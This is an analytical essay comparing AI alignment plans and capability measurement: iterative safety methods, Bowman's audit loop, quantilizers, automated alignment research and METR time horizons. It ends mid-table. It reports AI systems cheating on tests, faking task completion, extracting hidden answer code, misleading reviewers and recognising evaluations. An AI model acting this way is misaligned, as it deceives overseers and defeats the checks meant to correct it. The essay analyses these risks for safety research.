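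Progress that is smooth relative to inputs can still be explosive in calendar time. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a growth model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems and I the research effort. The proportional growth rate of A is θA^(−β)I^λ, where θ is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, then I = cA, and the growth rate becomes θc^λA^(λ−β). The growth rate falls as A increases if λ is smaller than β, but if λ is greater, each improvement speeds up the next, and in the model A becomes infinite in a finite time.

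The best data are for computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the ratio λ/β at 0.83, about one standard error below the threshold of 1. In other areas of software the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes growth look too fast, and holds the stock of computers fixed, which makes growth look too slow. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway growth is plausible and that they should prepare for it.

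In *45*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2025) asked the paper's co-author Samuel Albanie how anyone could test and repair methods at such speed. Filan described developers whose safety measures will last through the next doubling of research effort, and who have worked out measures for the stretch beyond that by the time effort has grown by a factor of 1.3. Albanie agreed with this description. Filan then supposed that these milestones came every three days, and later every day and a half, too fast for any human team. Albanie said AI systems would have to do much of the safety work by then, and that progress would have to stop if developers couldn't become confident enough in the arrangement.

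The plan therefore relies on somebody being willing to stop. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah, speaking only for himself, said that his team at Google DeepMind is advisory and that the chief executive can overrule its recommendations. He didn't think a veto would be healthy, and saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

Even a company that wants to fix a model's safety problems may be slow to do it. Shah explained that a model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly interfere with the others. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. When a problem appears after release, the company mostly adjusts filters outside the model, which are easier to change but can't solve everything.

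Google DeepMind allows for some delay by setting its capability thresholds below the level it considers dangerous. If last month's model was under the threshold, Shah thinks it is reasonable to assume that this month's model is not yet dangerous. But he applies this reasoning only to capability. He told 80,000 Hours that a model's tendency to behave badly could change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have big effects. He thinks developers whose safety case relies on a model's good intentions need to test each new model before they deploy it.

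### Risks the plan leaves for later

Shah and colleagues postpone several risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. These include systems that edit their own weights, new kinds of danger from superintelligence, and goal drift, in which a system that keeps learning during use forms new concepts and ends up with different aims from those it had after training.

Shah and colleagues deferred the risk of goal drift because models were still poor at learning new things during use. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Leading models now score highly on the first version of these puzzles. This weakens one of the reasons for deferring the risk, though it doesn't show that goal drift has arrived, since solving puzzles is very different from revising one's aims. Shah and colleagues wanted developers to keep monitoring models'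 ability to learn during use so that they would notice when goal drift became more plausible. Their plan depends on developers doing this and returning to the risks they deferred.

### Bumpers for an early AGI

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher, proposed another version of the approach in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), a blog post giving his own opinions. The post is about an early AGI that matches human experts in at least some important fields. Its title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman expects developers to align models poorly at first, so he wants many safeguards that catch a misaligned model and let them try again.

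Developers would take a model trained to predict text and train it further to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points they would audit it with many methods in parallel, such as examining its internal computations, prompting it out of its usual role as an assistant, and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would work out roughly what caused it, go back to a point before the problem arose, change the training and repeat the process. They would release the model once the warning signs had stopped, and keep monitoring it. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment seemed so hard.

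Bowman gives a small example. Partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, exploited loopholes in coding tasks. Developers found this in tests and adjusted the training, which partly fixed it. Bowman admits that the released model still took frustrating shortcuts, and that the company thought it worth releasing anyway.

He hypothesizes that developers should reach a model without warning signs after fairly few attempts, and that this model should very probably be aligned. A calculation with invented figures shows how these two claims are connected. Suppose a misaligned model has a 1% chance of passing every check, an aligned model always passes, and developers learn nothing between attempts.

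| Share of attempts that produce a misaligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 9.2 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50 | 50% |

Checks that give good assurance when half of all attempts succeed give almost none when 99% fail, so a developer who needs 50 attempts should suspect the model that finally passes. Developers would learn from each failure. If they found the real cause, later attempts would be better than the table assumes, but if they only trained away the symptom, they would be selecting for flawed models that the checks miss. Bowman thinks developers with excellent and varied checks might run the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three checks and bad luck, even a handful of attempts could lead to failure.

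Bowman wants the checks to be largely independent. Six independent checks that each catch 70% of misaligned models would together miss only 0.07% of them. But if 5% of misaligned models had some feature that hid them from all six, the checks would miss about 5%, and improving each one separately would hardly help. Bowman expects that developers could build about half a dozen checks that no model at this level of capability could evade all of. He proposes that researchers who know all the checks try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeeded, the checks would be inadequate, but if they failed, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many ways.

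Bowman acknowledges that his approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. He says it is likely to stop working for systems substantially better than people at reasoning, because the loop may never end and a model that passes may have evaded the checks in a way no human tester imagined. He comes close to explicitly accepting a non-robust design, since he describes the range of capability it covers and what may happen outside that range. He hopes that by the time the approach stops working, early AGI systems will be able to help with the next stage of safety research.

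### Whether this is a plan for superintelligence

Some years after his exchange with Demski, when Google had released Gemini 3, Shah discussed Google DeepMind's approach again on his own discussion page. A critic said the company's paper left so much about superintelligence to future work, and asked whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. Shah replied that if he personally had a plan, it might be to forecast capabilities and risks for some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat.

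The critic thought this amounted to making up the plan along the way. He argued that large projects such as the Apollo programme had rough roadmaps early on, and he urged Shah to tell his company's leaders plainly that none existed for superintelligence. Shah said that in his experience detailed roadmaps suit projects of up to about ten person-years, not large and novel ones. The critic said he would accept a list of core problems with plausible solutions to try, and Shah answered that the paper already provided one. Shah thought the paper's defences could extend to superintelligence, especially the methods for training an aligned model, though he expected problems he hadn't foreseen.

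Another participant questioned the idea of endless revision. Engineers keep building faster rockets, but all rockets obey Newton's laws, and the mathematics of steering them stays much the same. If alignment has laws like these, researchers who keep patching methods may be putting off the work that would make the patches unnecessary. Shah's view fits better if alignment has no such laws, or if nobody will find them soon.

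In June 2026, a researcher with Resolution, a new nonprofit, gave Tom Reed a milder criticism. The researcher thinks the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but is alarmed that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a crucial shift as models move beyond human intelligence.

Shah accepts part of the worry about such a shift, agreeing that developers must at some point trust a system that could take over to methods they have tested only on systems too weak to do so. He argues that the gap between those two systems is much smaller than the gap between Gemini 3 and superintelligence, so developers can solve most of the problem beforehand. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a single leap from today's models. But the size of the gap is a less convincing measure of difficulty, because a small gain in capability could cause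 a large change in behaviour, such as a treacherous turn, which Shah agrees safety methods must withstand.

### What the view argues and what it assumes

Shah argues that a series of limited methods can replace one unlimited method if capability grows smoothly with inputs, failures show up while people can still repair them, and developers stop when they can't repair a failure. A supporter of the omnipotence test could accept this reasoning and still reject the conclusion by denying that the conditions hold.

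The support for these conditions varies widely. Shah and colleagues defend approximate continuity at length. Bowman's main evidence that testers can detect misalignment is that there have been essentially no natural cases that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is somewhat reassuring, but the record would not include a misaligned model that nobody had caught. Whether developers will stop is a question of governance, which Shah and colleagues call at least as important as technical work but leave outside their paper.

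Bowman also has a practical argument that doesn't depend on the loop being very safe. He thinks a real understanding of alignment could easily take many years, and that nobody can count on having that long because companies are competing. Building more checks, he argues, would therefore raise developers' confidence faster than working on theory. He treats how confident they should be before deploying a system as a separate question, which he leaves open.

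## The case for a deliberately limited system used for one purpose

Shah and Bowman expect developers to keep building stronger systems and replacing safety methods that stop working. The third answer is for developers to build one non-robust AGI, keep it weak, use it for a finite task, and then stop. They would need safety methods for only one capability range, which they would choose themselves.

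Yudkowsky's version is the task-directed AGI. Arbital explains it with two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A "genie" carries out orders, while a "sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could, but a genie needs only enough power for its current order. It can also ask its users what they mean if it notices that an order is ambiguous. The users also have less to explain. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients is hard, but it may be easier than telling it everything that people value.

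The order given to the system must have a natural end. Painting one car pink has one if the system gains nothing by painting a second. Making as much money as possible has none, because more effort always brings a higher score. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to be strong enough for a "pivotal act", roughly one that changes the world's situation decisively. If a developer used its AGI for something minor and then stopped, other developers could still build a dangerous one. Arbital's page suggests that aiming for a genie, an AGI that carries out orders, might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

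### How limited systems fit with the omnipotence test

Yudkowsky wants the system's limits to come from what it tries to do, so this proposal doesn't have to conflict with his omnipotence test, which a design fails if only weakness keeps it safe. Arbital's *Limited AGI* applies the non-adversarial principle here as "don't run the search". An ideal genie would pass the test because it would have no use for a second pink car and wouldn't look for more paint even if it became omnipotent. A system that wanted to paint every car but stopped at one because it ran out of paint would fail.

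Yudkowsky also recommended that researchers think about sovereigns first, list all the problems, and then check which are easier for a genie. He thought researchers who started with genies would cross problems off the list too early. On this view, the strict standard is useful for finding problems even if nobody can build a sovereign that meets it.

Nobody has shown how to build the ideal genie either. More power helps with almost any task, so designers would have to remove the incentive to gain power throughout the system. They also can't easily make the genie good at one subject and bad at another, because a general system has no separate, handmade modules for cars and planes. They may or may not be able to limit its overall capability. A working genie would also give its users unusual power for as long as they have the genie, which Arbital describes as its obvious disadvantage.

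Christiano thought the limits would add little safety. He also thought they would be a great burden, because people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. He preferred an AI that predicts what its users would say and asks them only occasionally, and he expected most wrong predictions to cause harmless failures. Yudkowsky replied that a strong search might find a plan that the users would approve by mistake and that would kill them. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a cautious genie.

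### The quantilizer

Few proposals for limited systems specify exactly how far developers can push them. The quantilizer is an exception. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, designed it for cases where the designers' measure of success leaves out something they care about. The abstract of her paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduced ahead of a 2016 workshop, gives the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would work like this:

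1. Designers choose a baseline of ordinary actions, such as the trades that people make, with a probability for each.
2. The system ranks these actions by the designers' measure, such as expected profit.
3. It keeps the best fraction q and discards the rest.
4. It picks at random from what is left, in proportion to the baseline probabilities.

If q is 1, the system imitates the baseline. As q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary maximiser that always takes the highest-scoring action.

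Suppose an ordinary action is catastrophic with probability c. Keeping only the best fraction q of actions makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. The probability of catastrophe is therefore at most c/q, which it reaches if every catastrophic action scores well enough to remain. The table shows this bound when c is one in a million.

| Fraction q | Highest possible risk from one action | Highest possible risk from 1,000 actions |
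|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | about 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 100% |

When q equals c, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is also a reason to use such a system briefly, since a risk of one in 10,000 per action grows to about one in 10 over 1,000 actions.

The quantilizer's main attraction is that the bound holds however badly the designers chose their measure. *Optimization Amplifies* described how strong search can turn a small error in the objective into a disaster, whereas a quantilizer limits the damage from any such error. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives another of Taylor's results. Among strategies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the baseline, quantilizing gets the highest expected score on the designers' measure.

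In practice, the designers have to know the chance that an ordinary action causes a catastrophe. To show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that this chance is below one in a million, they would need about three million ordinary actions without a catastrophe. They would also have to recognise any catastrophe that occurred, including one whose effects appeared only years later.

The figures for 1,000 actions also assume that c applies to each action separately, whatever the system did before. But a catastrophe might require several actions that are harmless alone. If q is 0.01, a quantilizer can make a particular sequence of three actions up to a million times as likely as in the baseline. Designers who know only that ordinary people produce a catastrophic sequence one time in a million then have no guarantee. They could quantilize over whole plans instead of single actions, but the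 system would then have to generate and rank them.

A quantilizer is also poor at tasks that need an extraordinary action. With q at 0.01, it does about as well as someone who collects 100 ordinary attempts and uses one of the best. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would achieve a pivotal act, the designers would need a q of around one in a billion, far below any value of c they could plausibly establish.

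### Using a limited system to build its successor

The training scheme that Demski and Shah argued about used quantilizers to choose AI systems. As Demski describes it in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, people would supply the first baseline and the first measure of quality, and a quantilizer would use them to select a system that answers questions. The selected systems would then supply the baseline and the measure for the next round, and the process would repeat until another round made no difference.

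Demski pointed out that each round adds its own risk, so the bound on the total weakens until it guarantees nothing. With a risk of 0.01% per round, the sum reaches 100% after 10,000 rounds. Even this assumes that c stays the same, but people have vetted only the first baseline, and a later one may be more dangerous because an earlier system proposed it. One reader compared this to evolution, in which an organism can't change itself much within a generation, but there is little limit to how far a species can change over many.

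Demski suggested that if each round also made the systems better at spotting catastrophes, the risk per round might fall fast enough to keep the total small. If it halved every round, for example, a first-round risk of 0.01% would add up to no more than 0.02% over any number of rounds. However, the earlier systems would have to judge whether the risk had really halved, and one bad judgement could lead to a catastrophe.

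Demski found another difficulty that can arise in the first round. The search has to find a system that fits human feedback closely, and such systems are rare. He suspected that systems with different but equally coherent values would be more common. Since those would be catastrophic, c would be larger than q, and the bound would be useless. Sampling only small changes to a system that already works might help, but a single changed answer can alter everything that follows. He didn't consider these problems fatal, but began to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

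These results favour using a limited system for something other than making AI. But the use researchers have discussed most is safety research for stronger systems.

### Safety research as the single purpose

In March 2022, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed building an AI just aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He borrowed the idea of a minimal viable product, the simplest version of a product that is still useful. He argued that people might never solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, but they might manage this smaller part and get the AI's help with the rest.

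Leike thought the system could be quite limited. It wouldn't need open internet access, and it wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew as long as it sometimes said something helpful. It also wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. He found judging whether an idea was promising much easier than producing one, and wondered how good the best idea might be if the system generated 100 or even a million. But as in the planner and verifier calculation, a million ideas would give fallible judges many chances to approve a bad one.

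Some people doubt that anyone can judge such work. He replied that if researchers can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they won't adopt good proposals from people either. This is a fair point about missing good proposals, but it is less reassuring about accepting bad ones, because human researchers produce far fewer proposals than an AI would and aren't trained for years on what reviewers approve.

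Leike's proposal became the basis of a large project at OpenAI, described in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He and Ilya Sutskever led a team that planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at about human level, and to use it to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years. Leike has since moved to Anthropic.

The proposal assumes that some level of capability is high enough to be useful and low enough to be safe. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2022 statement of its approach (reposted by dmm, 2022) that there may be no such level, because even the weakest model able to contribute to alignment research could be too dangerous if its own alignment were poor. Leike also admitted that a system very similar to his might speed up general AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* adds that commercial incentives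 would probably push companies to use it for both.

When Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* appeared on the Alignment Forum, one researcher who replied was hopeful about early AI systems but thought delegating research to them could fail in many ways. They considered getting good research out of those systems about as important as people doing the research themselves. The two aims also support each other, since people who have done a lot of alignment work are better placed to automate it.

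Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* argues for using the most advanced AI systems to improve safety, and his *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) focuses on research. He adopts Leike's idea of a minimal product and sets the target at AI that can do alignment research as well as top human experts. This may be necessary if AI progresses too fast for people to do enough research in time. He wants developers to automate experimental work first, because experiments give clearer feedback than conceptual arguments, and then use the results to make progress on the conceptual problems. He thinks the effort has a real chance of success but could fail because people can't evaluate the research, because the AI systems secretly work against them, or because there is too little time or money.

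### Research that looks right but is wrong

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the UK's AI Security Institute, examines this kind of plan. Its version is based loosely on Leike's proposal, Carlsmith's essay and Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). Developers begin with AI agents that can do experimental work. They check that these agents aren't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. People and agents then assess the next generation of agents together. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new agents, which help to assess the generation after them. People hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

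In this plan each system has fixed capabilities and a limited job, but the job includes producing a stronger system. The third answer therefore merges with the second, and the developers no longer really stop. Each assessment also has to cover the next system's conduct and establish that people will be able to evaluate that system's research well enough to assess the system after it.

The plan could fail if the first agents sabotaged the research, or if nobody found a way to align the next system. In the second case, the developers would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that honest agents could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

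The difficulty comes from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where there is no clear standard of success and human judgement is systematically flawed. Safety research has many such tasks because developers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm to see what it does. They have to test weaker models or use harmless situations, then judge how well the results apply to the real case. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes of judgement, but in alignment a mistake might come to light only after developers have deployed a dangerous system.

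People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI agents to be harder to find. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors that reviewers usually catch and 10 that they always miss. Training that rewards the reviewers' approval could remove the 100 and leave the 10. The research would then look much better because reviewers would find nothing wrong with it. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

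Even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty, people or agents could combine the results badly. Ten papers might each give evidence that the next system is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail, much as Bowman's six checks would all miss a model with one well-hidden feature. Agents make this more likely because they share weights and training data and can write more papers than anyone has time to compare.

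Existing models give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The tests suggest that pressure to produce a result can lead a model to fake one. People can often catch these errors today, but developers can't assume they would notice a fake in a long theoretical argument.

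### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested how well AI can do the more measurable part of this work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, early 2026) asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) was a wider study in which agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour.

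For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues chose a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train it. The agents read a survey of earlier research, then repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and shared the result. They could continue for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on test questions, and a separate copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code before each run.

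Chen and colleagues measured a method's success by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closed half the gap. They combined three to five benchmarks for each behaviour with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored 0% overall, where an ordinary average would give 60%. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

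| Behaviour | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect its output | 60% |
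| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten behaviours, the best method beat the untrained model both on the benchmarks that the agents had worked on and on a benchmark they never saw. It also did better in almost every comparison on Petri, an auditing tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

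The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is direct evidence about robustness to scaling up. But a 4.7-fold increase is only about two-thirds of an order of magnitude, and the models were all far weaker than the agents. Further runs reduced all ten behaviours together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better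 than agents that chose their own direction.

The agents mostly refined published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one such technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, the winning method did much better in the Petri audit for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

The experiment closest to a handoff used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced these figures, so they are weaker evidence than the audits in the main experiments. The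 two models were also close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an Epoch AI index.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the 39 produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as best. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

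### Failures that people cannot grade

The study gives good evidence that AI agents can reduce a known failure when developers have several sound tests for it. It gives much less evidence about the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that benchmarks could score. People had already decided what counted as deception or sycophancy and how to measure it. A retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is worded more carefully. It drops "reliably" from the title and no longer describes the benchmarks as objective in the introduction.

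Some dangerous failures may have no benchmark because they are new or were too rare in weaker models to study, so agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict each new generation's failures from those of earlier generations, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Both would help with failures that resemble earlier ones. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

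Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing a fix for these would take far longer than a 30-minute training run, so an automated researcher could test far fewer ideas, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thought this imbalance might be impossible to remove. Developers can ultimately judge capability research by objective results such as revenue, and try again when it fails, but they can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be wrong.

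Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for work that people can't grade. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over, but they couldn't directly check whether it had. Or they could divide a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of these would still be matters of opinion, and nobody has a good method for combining judgements whose errors are related.

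They propose to test such methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. Non-experts would supervise the agents, and experts would then check how well the supervision worked. Another option is to use research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that the researchers know the right answer and the model doesn't. Success on these tests would be encouraging, but they would only include questions that someone had been able to answer, and a handoff to systems beyond human level would eventually involve questions that nobody can answer.

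## Whether developers can know a system's capability and keep it there

In defending methods that work only for the next range of capability, Shah asked Demski to picture a system with five times the intelligence of a human, "whatever that means". Demski's main doubt was about the number, because tools that suit such a system protect people only if the developers are confident that it is no more than five times as capable. If it is far more capable, an earlier version asked to examine its reasoning may not be able to follow that reasoning.

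Demski doubted developers could be that confident, because a model's performance on a task can understate what it can do. His example was GPT-3, which imitates human writers moderately well but can imitate a far wider variety of them than any one person can. When GPT-3 accurately predicts what someone with little medical knowledge would write next, it reproduces that person's mistakes, which Demski called "playing dumb". He thought this was probably why Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, had predicted that GPT-3 could give better medical advice than any doctor if people could get it to stop doing this.

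Even developers who knew a system's capability level would need reason to think their tools worked at that level. Demski found it hard to make a strong argument about one particular scale unless developers could run experiments at that scale. To experiment safely on a system five times as capable as a human, they must already have made it safe in some other way. He conceded that arguments meant to hold at every scale are also hard to make.

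Shah withdrew the figure and restated his claim in orders of magnitude of computing power, model size and data. Developers can measure all three directly, whereas they have to estimate capability. But the restatement only helps if a given increase in these inputs brings a roughly predictable increase in capability.

### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, measures capability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the professionals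 took, and the 50% time horizon is the time at which that chance is one half.

A model with a two-hour time horizon can't do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects a model's horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A developer therefore can't learn much from one figure about the tasks a model is best at, and a safety method that relies on the model being weak may fail on those tasks first.

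METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different estimates of its time horizon, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
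|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring how much honest work a model can do. It makes less sense when assessing how dangerous the model could be, because any attempt at containment has to withstand the same skill at finding and using holes in a test environment.

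METR was also running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The uncertainty was already large below that level. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note, it was unclear whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

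METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but people have to judge the results, so the measurements are subject to the errors in human judgement that worried Bowkis and colleagues.

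### Errors in the scale

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the calculation without this assumption. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version. Developers can therefore be more confident about how fast capability is rising than about its present level, which was the subject of Demski's doubt.

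New tests can change the estimate of an old model's capability. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed.

"Five times as capable" also means different things at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement would use up a developer's tenfold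 safety margin if the model started at 3 minutes, but it would take a larger one if the model started at 30.

### Whether tests overstate or understate ability

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks badly overstate what models can do in real research, which is messier, citing data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These figures imply a 50% horizon of no more than about four hours for OpenAI's own research, well below METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

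Naam's argument is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a model can take over, but it is less reassuring about safety. A model that fails at most long research tasks may still be very good at a narrow, well-specified one, such as finding a software flaw. Overestimating a model can also cause harm if developers rely on it to check another AI's plans, because a verifier that is weaker than they think will miss more bad plans than they expect.

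Some tests have shown more ability than researchers expected. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without such reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A developer who had used that forecast to decide how much a model could work out without writing it down would have been wrong within months.

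### Models that recognise a test

Demski's GPT-3 underperformed only because of how OpenAI had trained it. A model that recognises a test could underperform on purpose, or could behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. These findings include only the awareness that testers detected.

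METR found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, OpenAI would probably catch more serious tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thought the usual tests before release could not settle whether they had, since that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

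Testers try to bring out a model's full ability. METR runs the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses software that gives it suitable tools, fixes spurious failures and checks that it had enough computing budget. The result is the best performance METR could get in a week or two. It is good evidence that the model is at least that capable but much weaker evidence that it is no more capable, and a developer who accepts a non-robust design needs to know the upper limit.

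### What can raise capability after the decision

Even if a developer has measured a system's capability well and decided that its safety method covers that level, the system can become more capable in use while its weights stay the same, as in the robot experiments. Extra computing time is only one possible cause.

| What can change | What the developer can limit | What it can't limit or can only estimate |
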